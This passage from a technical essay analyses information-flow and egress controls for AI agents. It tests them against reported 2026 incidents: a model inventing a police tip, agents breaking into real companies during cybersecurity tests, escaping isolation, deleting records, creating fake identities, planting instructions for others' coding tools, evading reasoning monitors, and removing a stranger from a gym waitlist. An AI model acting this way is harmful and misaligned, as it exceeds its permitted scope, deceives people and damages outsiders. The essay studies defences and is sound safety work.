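the context is trusted, or M ⊆ R.

Otherwise, the policy engine asks a human reviewer and lists the people who would gain access.

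Suppose Mark's diagnosis is labeled as readable only by Mark and Jane, and is stored in a private workspace whose contents count as trusted. If a planted instruction leads the agent to post the diagnosis to a channel that includes Emily, the reviewer sees a warning. But if Jane types the same instruction herself, the agent posts the diagnosis, just as Alex could post Priya's figures where Marco would read them.

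The rule's stated aim is robust declassification. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic define this in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* as giving attackers no control over whether information is released or which information it is. An attacker who interferes with the system then learns no more than one who only watches. They caution that this isn't a complete test of whether a release is secure. Microsoft's rule may meet the definition in Jane's case, since no attacker influenced her instruction, but Mark's diagnosis still reaches Emily.

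Chong and Myers's *Decentralized Robustness* extends the idea to people who don't trust each other. Their version requires that, from every party's point of view, nobody who gains access to information has influenced its release. They give the example of a sealed-bid auction, where Bob must not be able to make the system reveal Alice's bid before he has bid, or trick it into revealing her bid for the next item.

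This stronger test would prevent Emily from triggering the release of Mark's diagnosis, but it would still let Jane release it to Emily. Jane could already read the diagnosis, so she gains no access by releasing it, and Emily gains access without having influenced the decision.

Stopping Jane requires a rule about authority. With the owner label {Mark: Mark, Jane}, the policy engine would drop the exception for trusted contexts. If R_o is the set of readers that owner o allows, a message may go only if

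M ⊆ R_o for every owner o.

If the check fails, the engine asks the owner whose policy blocks the message. Jane's agent has her authority but not Mark's, so her instruction can't add Emily to Mark's readers. The table compares the two rules in four cases.

| Case | Microsoft's sample rule | Owner-held label |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction makes the agent post Mark's diagnosis to Emily's channel | Asks a reviewer | Blocks unless Mark agrees |
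| Jane tells the agent to post it there | Allows | Blocks unless Mark agrees |
| Jane tells the agent to report Mark's threats to a child-protection channel | Allows | Blocks unless Mark agrees |
| The agent infers Mark's illness from public posts and tells Emily | Allows | Allows |

The owner-held label would also require a reliable way to reach Mark and confirm his identity. Myers and Liskov assume that such authentication exists. Colleagues often share a company directory, but a stranger mentioned in a document may have no account to respond from. If the engine treats silence as refusal, it will block many harmless messages.

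### Reporting abuse

In the third case, Mark has sent Jane messages threatening a child. Microsoft's sample rule lets her report them because it leaves the decision to her, but the owner-held label gives Mark a veto. Even asking for his consent could do harm, because it would warn him about the report.

Mark's veto is even harder to defend if he has threatened Jane herself. The messages are then as much about her as about him, but a label based on their source makes Mark their only owner. Adding Jane as a co-owner wouldn't help, because every owner has to agree to a release. She could still forward the messages by hand, since the rule applies only to her agent. That limits the harm to Jane, but it also means the label can't stop her from exposing Mark's diagnosis the same way.

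Contextual integrity can justify an exception, since consent is only one possible transmission principle. The operator could add an official child-protection service as a permitted reader:

{Mark: Mark, Jane, child-protection service}.

The policy engine can enforce this exception by checking the destination, without judging whether a message describes abuse. But the exception would let through a false report, or an unrelated diagnosis sent to the same service. The exception also wouldn't help someone who wants to tell a friend or a lawyer about abuse. Listing every legitimate confidant would be impossible, and letting the user add any recipient would restore the original gap.

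The operator would also have to add this exception without Mark's agreement, because an abuser is unlikely to authorise reports about himself. This departs from Myers and Liskov's rule that only an owner can relax a policy.

### Facts inferred from public data

Owner labels make no difference in the fourth case. Suppose an agent finds public posts about Mark's charity run, his support group and his time off work, and concludes that he has depression. Each post may flow to anyone, so their join is also public:

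public ⊔ public ⊔ public = public.

The conclusion therefore has no restriction for Mark to enforce, even though he never told anyone about his illness.

Nissenbaum argues that people keep some privacy interest in information about themselves even when others can see it. Fellow shoppers can look into someone's cart, but that doesn't mean a data broker may combine such observations into a profile. Nissenbaum also retells an anecdote from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder, and a party guest later says that he was the first to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, but neither remark is enough alone.

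Flow control can restrict information produced by combining data if the inputs already have restrictive labels. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) find that it is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks from combining data and inferences across sessions. But a join only combines the inputs' existing restrictions, so the result of combining public inputs is also labelled public. A designer could require that any statement about a named person's health carry that person's label, but software would first have to recognise such statements, probably using another model.

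FlowSeal's checker could catch the inference if Mark's diagnosis were already registered, because it compares the message with his records regardless of where the agent got the idea. But if the checker blocks correct guesses and lets wrong ones through, a blocked message can confirm a guess. Myers and Liskov warned in 1997 that a check made while a program runs can reveal information by failing.

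An agent may leave out a sensitive fact but include enough detail for a recipient with background knowledge to deduce it. Staab and colleagues built a defence in which, before the agent sends anything, a model predicts what each recipient could deduce from it. Across six models, the defence raised the share of task series completed without a detected privacy violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. If the model remains uncertain, it can consult the user, but it doesn't consult the person the information is about.

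## Protecting other people's systems and decisions about them

Integrity labels could protect outsiders' records from changes the owner wouldn't accept, much as confidentiality labels protect outsiders' information from the wrong readers.

The classic rule for keeping less trusted data from affecting more trusted data, directly or indirectly, comes from Kenneth Biba, who worked on military computer security in the 1970s. Biba ranked programs and data by trustworthiness. A program may change data at its own level or below, but not above it. It also may not read data below its own level, because that data could then influence what the program writes to more trusted data.

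Agent systems apply this idea from the user's point of view. Costa and colleagues' integrity check tests whether the user can trust an action's origin, but the owner of the system that the action changes may not trust the user.

### A clinic's booking record

Suppose a clinic accepts changes to a patient's booking record only from {clinic, patient}. An agent reads a web page about back pain and then asks the clinic to move the appointment. As with Alex's emails, the request is labeled with everyone who could have influenced it, {user, web page author, model}.

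Let I(a) be the set of parties who influenced action a, and let A(r) be the set that the owner of resource r accepts. An outward integrity rule would allow the action only if

I(a) ⊆ A(r).

The request fails even if the user is the patient, because the clinic's list would then include the user but not the page's author or the model.

This rule combines existing ideas. Writer sets are already used on the user's side, and the rule lets owners control changes in the way that Myers and Liskov's labels let them control disclosure. None of the agent systems discussed so far enforces it.

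Taken literally, the rule would exclude every agent, because a model influences every request an agent makes. The clinic would have to add particular models to its list, and the table assumes it has added one.

| Who influenced the request | Check on the user's side | Clinic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, accepted model | Allows | Allows |
| Patient, accepted model, web page author | Blocks or asks the patient | Blocks, even if the patient approves |
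| Patient's former partner, accepted model | Allows, if the former partner is the user | Blocks, if the clinic can tell who is asking |
| Patient who books ten appointments and attends none, accepted model | Allows | Allows |

The case in the third row is the reason for the rule. A former partner who knows the patient's password is a fully trusted user of their own agent, so the usual check would let that agent cancel the patient's appointment.

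The second row shows the main drawback, because people often look something up before they book. The agent could avoid the problem by planning the booking before it reads the page, or by keeping the page's text in a variable that the planner doesn't open. The clinic could also text the proposed time to the patient and treat a confirmed booking as the patient's own. This is endorsement, with the clinic deciding when it applies.

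A harder problem is that the clinic can't see what the agent has read. The agent's operator would have to calculate the writer set and send it with the request, and the clinic would have to believe it. A dishonest or careless operator could leave out the web page.

### The nearest existing design

Lee and Lee describe a system for dataspaces, networks in which organisations share data under negotiated agreements. A company may send an agent to access another's data, and that agent can delegate to agents the data's provider has never heard of. Lee and Lee assume that the model behind the visiting agent is hostile, so the provider's own software checks each of the agent's requests against the agreement.

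The check covers which fields the agent requests, for what purpose, and how many times the task has been delegated, but not who influenced the request, so it isn't the writer-set rule. It does show that an owner can enforce conditions on someone else's agent. The contents of protected fields reached the model in 105 of 105 test cases when only the prompt told the agent to protect them, and in none when software applied the agreement to each tool call. Sensitive values outside the named fields still got through in all seven cases that tested for them.

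The owner's rules also need protection from agents. Lee and Lee let an agent draft a policy but require a person to approve it before it takes effect, because an instruction planted in the source data could influence the draft. They tried 90 small edits to a sample agreement, and 75 changed what it allowed or required. Six of those 75 changed only how a field was classified and left the policy's text the same, and a tool that compared the old and new policies flagged none of them. At the clinic, an agent could cause the same problem by redefining who counts as a "patient" without editing the rule that patients may change bookings.

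### How an owner could state whom it accepts

Issuing a credential is the firmest way for an owner to state its acceptance. The clinic might give a patient's agent a digital token that permits one booking, and its server would refuse any agent without one. Zhou and Zhang report that emerging industry standards cover authentication and broad permissions. These standards include the authorisation rules for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Research designs are more precise, and one binds a signed credential to a specific call. In another, a separate custodian holds the user's credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved, so the agent never has them.

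A credential shows that someone granted authority, but not who influenced how it was used. An agent with a valid booking token may still have picked the date because of something on a stranger's web page. Many sites also issue credentials only to people, so an agent that logs in as a patient appears to the site to be that patient.

On the open web, the oldest signal is *robots.txt*, a public file in which a site lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised the format in 2022. Compliance is voluntary, and under the standard the file doesn't authorise access. The file can name crawlers and pages, but it can't express a rule that a patient's agent may move only that patient's appointments. It was also designed for programs that collect pages in bulk, so it's unclear how it applies to an agent visiting one page for one user.

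In 2025 an IETF working group began developing a vocabulary for sites to state their preferences about AI. A site could, for example, permit search engines to index its text but object to its use for training models. These preferences mostly concern what happens to content after someone has collected it, so they would do little to protect a booking record. Another IETF effort, *Web Bot Auth*, would let sites verify who operates an agent. The operator signs each web request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against the operator's published public key. Both efforts were still at the draft stage at the end of 2025.

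An operator's proxy could add the operator's real name to each request, and a signature would make that name hard to forge. The company flooded by the price-monitoring agent could then block that operator's traffic without blocking anyone else's. But the signature identifies only one member of the writer set, and a site can't tell whether an unsigned request came from a person or an agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

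A US court case concerns a shopping agent that customers invited and the store's owner refused. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a *user-agent string*, the text by which a browser identifies itself, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

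In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from Amazon customers' accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On her reasoning, a user's permission isn't enough. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused her order and vacated it on 4 August.

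The appeals court held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It did not hold that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The statute applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the court classed the assistant as a tool, so the person accessing Amazon's computers was the customer. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability.

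The writer-set rule would give a different answer from the court's. If Amazon lets only itself and the customer change an account, the rule blocks a purchase influenced by both the customer and Perplexity's model. The court attributed the access to a single actor, whereas an integrity label lists everyone who influenced the purchase. Owners who want this broader test can't rely on this ruling for it.

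The decision is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an agent could still break the anti-hacking laws if it had more autonomy or if its maker's servers contacted the site directly. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid such connections. A developer could follow that advice and still burden the site just as much, because the same clicks would arrive from the customer's machine.

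The court also left contract and tort claims open, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the August ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. No court has yet given a final ruling on Amazon's claims.

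Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon was by then relying more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the stores Muse could use. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

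Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. That is a commercial interest, and a customer may well prefer an agent that ignores the recommendations. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer, because site owners need the power to refuse hostile traffic but will claim more of it than they need, and ordinary people can't check the terms of every site they visit. The writer-set rule has the same weakness because it enforces whatever list the owner writes. A clinic can use it to keep out impostors, but a dominant shop can also use it to keep out price-comparison tools.

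### Equal treatment as a flow rule

An agent can also harm an outside party by influencing a decision about them, even if it changes nothing they own and reveals nothing about them. For example, when an employer's agent screens job applicants, the applicants are outside parties, and the instruction to screen them comes from a trusted user.

Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, adapt noninterference, the requirement that secrets have no effect on what an observer sees. They treat a protected trait, such as gender or age, as the secret, and the decision as what the observer sees. Let P(g, u) be the decision for an applicant with protected trait g and other attributes u. The program treats people equally in this sense if, for all traits g₁ and g₂ and every u,

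P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u).

Suppose the agent invites applicants to interview based on a test marked out of ten. A rule that invites everyone with at least 7 satisfies the condition. A rule that requires 7 from men and 8 from women violates it, and one pair of applicants is enough to show this, because a man with 7 gets an interview and a woman with 7 does not.

Comparing the overall results for men and women can miss unequal treatment. Teuber and Beckert give an abstract example that can be adapted to hiring. Suppose half the women and half the men apply for the morning shift, and the rest apply for the evening shift. The agent invites only the women who applied for mornings and the men who applied for evenings. It invites half of each group, so the overall results look fair, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different.

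The condition allows a program to read a trait as long as the trait does not influence the decision. Germany's official program for calculating wage tax, for example, takes an employee's religion as an input because it also calculates church tax. Testing every combination of its 35 inputs would be impossible, so Teuber and Beckert ran an automatic analysis tool on the code for 2015 to 2023 and showed that religion did not affect the wage tax. A simple taint tracker with one label for the whole program would have marked the wage tax as influenced by religion.

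Some unequal treatment may be justified, just as some disclosures of secrets are. In one of the paper's examples, a lender requires a credit score of 6 from most applicants but 8 from people close to retirement, because they have less time to repay. The lender can declare this exception and prove that age affects the decision only for older applicants with scores between the two thresholds. An auditor can then question whether the exception is right without having to search for hidden ones.

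For yes-or-no decisions, Teuber and Beckert also measure how far a program falls short. If μ(g, u) is the probability of a "yes", their *fairness spread* is

S = Σᵤ Pr(u) · max [μ(g₁, u) − μ(g₂, u)],

where the maximum is over all pairs of groups. If the ten possible credit scores are equally common, the lender treats ages differently at two of them, 6 and 7, so S = 0.2. A rule that ignored age would have a spread of 0, and one that considered nothing else would have a spread of 1.

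### The postcode problem

These results assume that the protected trait is statistically independent of everything else the program reads. In hiring it rarely is.

Suppose the employer's agent adds two points to the test score of anyone who lives near the workplace, and invites applicants who reach 8. Test scores from 1 to 10 are equally common in every ethnic group, but 80 per cent of the majority group lives nearby and only 20 per cent of a minority group does. Nearby applicants need a test score of 6, so half of them succeed. Applicants from further away need 8, so 30 per cent succeed. The invitation rates are

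majority: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 46 per cent,

minority: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 34 per cent.

The agent never opens the application form's ethnicity field, which carries a protected label. The postcode has no such label, so the join of the labels on the postcode and the test score doesn't include ethnicity, and a policy engine would pass every decision. The equation for equal treatment doesn't reveal the problem either, because changing someone's ethnicity while keeping their postcode fixed doesn't change the result.

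Teuber and Beckert address this by adding a *causal model*, a set of equations for how the trait affects the other inputs. They then analyse the model and the decision program as one program. Changing the trait now also changes the postcode, the score and anything else that depends on the trait.

This can reverse which rule counts as fairer. In an invented model for the lender, people near retirement tend to live in areas that raise their credit score. A rule that did not use age had a fairness spread of 0.27, compared with 0.23 for a rule that required a higher score from older people. The higher threshold partly cancelled the advantage older applicants got from where they lived.

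In a second example, a car insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can observe only their gender and engine power. In the model, aggression and gender both affect which engine people choose, but only aggression causes accidents. Charging by engine power alone gives a spread of 0.36. If the insurer also considers gender, it can subtract gender's effect on engine power, so gender no longer affects the premium.

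Checking for a gender taint label would give the wrong result for both insurance rules. The check would allow the first, because engine power carries no gender label, and block the second, which uses gender in order to correct for it.

The employer could put the ethnicity label on postcodes too. But schools, names and gaps in employment can also reveal protected traits, and an agent that may use nothing connected with any of them has little left to judge applicants by. Someone has to supply the causal model that determines which connections matter, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Teuber and Beckert stress that their own models are only illustrations, and recommend publishing the assumptions behind a fairness proof along with the proof.

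Language models are also harder to check because these analysis tools need program code, and a hiring agent may simply read a CV and give an opinion. The employer could instead run the agent on pairs of CVs that differ only in gender. This takes at least two runs per applicant because, as Pandey and colleagues noted about disclosures, a single run can't reveal a conflict between runs. It takes many more if the model sometimes gives different answers for the same CV.

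Alternatively, the model could copy only the listed qualifications into a fixed form, and ordinary code could make the decision. Existing tools could then check the code, but not whether the model had filled in the form more generously for some applicants than for others.

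## What the controls would have done in the 2026 incidents

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed cases in which agents acted on people and organisations that had nothing to do with the agents' work. Nearly all of these happened during tests. A configuration mistake gave the agents internet access in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The testers allowed access in AISI's tests and in Anthropic's web-browsing tests, while the models in OpenAI's tests gained it by breaking out of isolation.

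### An invented tip about a homicide

In July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police ask the public for information about open cases, and submitted a tip about a real homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the site gave no description of a suspect.

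Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or making destructive submissions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the centre that vets tips for investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable". The article also says that knowingly giving police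 false information is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, but that the law refers to "a person".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action and concludes that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If the model had been told to stop there, adding the missing sentence to the Philadelphia prompt might not have been enough.

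### Two rules that block the tip

A proxy that allowed only requests that retrieve information, such as GET, would have blocked the tip if the form used POST, as forms that create a record normally do. Blocking it wouldn't have required deciding whether a homicide tip counts as "destructive". The test would have lost every task that ends in a submission, but the instructions already excluded logins, accounts and purchases, so the loss might have been modest. Many site searches would still have worked because they use GET.

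A sink would have had fewer drawbacks. Nobody needed the tip to arrive, so the proxy could have kept the submitted form and returned a plausible confirmation page, much as GQ did with spam. Anthropic would still have learned that the model invents evidence for the police, and could have done so the same day by checking what the sink had collected.

The other egress rules don't fit this case. Anthropic could not have written an allowlist in advance for randomly selected pages, and a single tip would not exceed any reasonable cap.

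FIDES's strict integrity rule would also have blocked the false tip, because the agent had read an outside web page and FIDES would therefore have labelled its next action untrusted. But that label doesn't depend on whether the tip is true. If a real witness asked an agent to tell the police what she saw, the agent would have to read the same page to find the form, so the rule would block her tip too.

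| | The agent has read an untrusted page | Everything the agent has read is trusted |
|---|---|---|
| True tip | Blocks | Allows |
| False tip | Blocks | Allows |

The relaxed version of the rule, which checks the choice of tool and recipient but not the text, would do better. The witness chose to contact the police before her agent read anything, so her tip could go through. In the Philadelphia test, the model chose its task after reading the page, so the relaxed rule would still block its tip. However, the rule would also let through a lie about a neighbour if the user named the police site and dictated the text.

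An invented sighting contains nobody's secret, so a confidentiality rule would not block it. The police could not easily protect themselves with a list of accepted writers either, because they take tips from strangers through their site and have no way to tell which of them are witnesses. They could refuse tips from agents that identify themselves, but they would then turn away any witness who uses such an agent.

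### Real companies in a simulated exercise

The most serious harm came from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic adds to its released models.

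Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's real data.
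- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the activity.

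By the time Anthropic reassessed the incidents in September, it had found a fourth, from January. This one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. In the reassessment, Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 deleted some of the records at the company it attacked. Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage, though it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for METR's own investigation.

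### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, it said it had inferred too much from what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and it identified two alignment problems. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

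The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each tool result from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

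Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Restricting the model with a proxy avoids this decline, because the proxy applies its rule equally strictly to every request.

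Anthropic also tried new monitors that review an agent's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Separate live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A proxy that checks only destinations can't be misled in this way because it doesn't process the model's reasoning.

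### A closed network and a named target

An egress policy that blocked all outside connections would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would have interfered little with the exercises, which were supposed to run on a practice network. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. So the exercises had the right rule, but nobody had checked that the software enforced it.

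Anthropic describes its fixes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Prompts should also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because the claim in these tests was false and may have made real systems look simulated.

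The repairs disrupted Anthropic's work, mostly while the company was installing them. It paused outside evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted some of the riskier training for several weeks.

In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, the models broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The flaw was in the software that enforced the egress policy, so a better-written policy would not have helped.

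Capability confinement would also have prevented Anthropic's incidents if each agent had held a grant only for particular machines in the exercise. The grant has to identify the machine itself, not just give its name. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional target's name matched a real website's domain, so an allowlist containing that name might have let the agent reach the real company. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem when it treated a file's name as permission to write to the file.

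Taint tracking fits these exercises badly. An agent can't attack a practice machine without acting on what the machine returns. If the operator labels those responses untrusted, the strict integrity rule ends the exercise almost immediately. If the operator assumes the network is closed and labels everything in the exercise trusted, a real company's responses are labeled trusted too.

The confidentiality check would miss the break-in too. Suppose an agent obtains a company's password and uses it to log in to that company's database. The only recipient of the password is the company, which already had the right to read it:

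{company} ⊆ {company}.

The check would pass. It could still stop the agent from sending the company's data to someone else, but only if the tracker had put a restrictive label on data that nobody expected the agent to have.

### Internet access by design

UK AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

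In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent deceptive messages to other people, planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools, and left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found the notes and used what the first agent had left behind.

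AISI noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on a person being careful.

AISI's rules allowed the connections, so no control malfunctioned. AISI allowed them partly to measure what the models could do with the same access to the open internet as a capable human attacker. It also says the agents needed access to download tools, but read-only access would have been enough for that. If the agents had no way around the proxy, read-only access would also have blocked the code submission, the new accounts and most of the messages.

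An allowlist would have been much weaker. The agent submitted its code on GitHub, which a tester would probably have approved because many tools can be downloaded there.

Read-only access would have made the test less realistic, since real attackers can post. A test copy of GitHub with simulated maintainers could restore some realism, but it might also make the results harder to interpret, because an agent that assumed the maintainers were simulated would be right.

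AISI's remedy is similar to the egress rules described earlier. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It is now building them into its cybersecurity tests and requiring testers to justify internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity testing.

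A strict integrity rule would have blocked the code submission because the agent had read public project pages first. The rule would also block an honest programmer's agent, which has to read a project before contributing to it. Neither the label nor the destination shows that an account belongs to an invented person.

Taint tracking could have helped the people whose coding tools the agent targeted. If they had been running Flowsh or something like it, their own agents would have treated the planted instructions as untrusted text. This is ordinary inward protection, and it would have protected outsiders from AISI's agents only if the outsiders had installed it themselves.

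In October, UK AISI reran the exercise from the incident in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

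### A place in a gym class

These cybersecurity tests are weak evidence of how often agents harm outsiders in ordinary use. The testers told the models to attack something and removed the usual filters. Some of AISI's prompts also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the exercise had no permitted solution. Anthropic says that such tests run many thousands of times and reward persistence. It also reports that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The Philadelphia test was closer to everyday use, because the model was on the market and the work was ordinary web browsing.

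*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes a case that occurred outside testing. An Australian named Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent, running on a Claude model, to book him a place in a popular morning class. The agent used a flaw in the gym's software to book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist without Andrew asking it to.

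An allowlist would not have protected the other customer, because the gym's website would have to be on it for the agent to book the class. Read-only access would have protected them, but the agent could not have made the booking. A narrow capability that only let the agent create one booking in Andrew's name, within the dates the gym allows, would have worked better. Andrew could have had his class without the other customer losing their place. But the gym would have to offer such a tool, or someone would have to build one that sits between the agent and the gym's website.

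The gym could also apply the owner's rule from the clinic example and accept changes to a customer's place only from {gym, that customer}. Andrew's agent would fail that check. But the gym's software didn't enforce its own booking dates, so it might not have enforced this rule either.

### Turning off the internet

In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The August default covered only cybersecurity evaluations, so it would not have applied to the web-browsing test that led to the police tip. The October suspension doesn't cover Anthropic's everyday use of its models, where some of the reported behaviour occurred, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

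Read-only access would have been a milder response, but it would have left part of the problem unsolved. In two of the cases that Anthropic disclosed with the police tip, a model obtained data for free that normally requires a fee. The publisher can lose money even if the agent only fetches a page. Read-only access is based on the assumption that reading is harmless, but a proxy can't tell from the request method whether the reader was supposed to pay.

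A complete cut-off prevents this, but then Anthropic can't observe how its models behave on live websites. A company whose customers use agents to shop and make bookings could not adopt it.

### Missing controls and missing rules

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents and AISI's were mostly failures to apply existing controls. "No outside connections" and "no submissions" are easy rules to write, and the tests could have run under them with some loss of realism. The police tip is a harder case because, although a rule against submissions would have stopped it, the problem was that nobody had seen anything, and no rule about sources, tools or destinations can express that.

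| Case | Tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | Read-only access | Blocks | Sending a form is a submission, whether the tip is true or false |
| Police tip | Strict integrity rule | Blocks | The agent had read an untrusted page; an honest tip fails too |
| Police tip | Confidentiality rule | Allows | An invented sighting contains no secret |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | No outside connections | Would have blocked | The testers intended this rule but did not check that it was in force |
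| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Capability for particular practice machines | Blocks | The real companies' machines are not in the grant |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Strict integrity rule | Stops the exercise or allows the attack | The result depends on how the operator labels the targets' responses |
| OpenAI's test | Isolated environment | Failed | The models broke the software that enforced it |
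| AISI's test | Read-only access | Blocks the code submission and new accounts | The agents needed the internet to download tools, not to post |
| AISI's test | Allowlist that includes GitHub | Allows | The harmful submission went to an approved site |
| AISI's test | Strict integrity rule | Blocks | The agent had read public pages; an honest contribution fails too |
| Gym waitlist | Allowlist | Allows | The gym's site is where the user wanted the agent to go |
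| Gym waitlist | Capability for one booking in the user's name | Blocks the removal, allows the booking | The grant does not cover other customers' places |
| Data behind a fee | Read-only access | Allows | The agent only reads |

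## What a rule over labels can and cannot decide

A rule that blocks the invented police tip also blocks a true one, because the policy engine receives the same information about both. The same problem arises whenever a harm depends on a fact the engine doesn't have.

### The matched-runs argument

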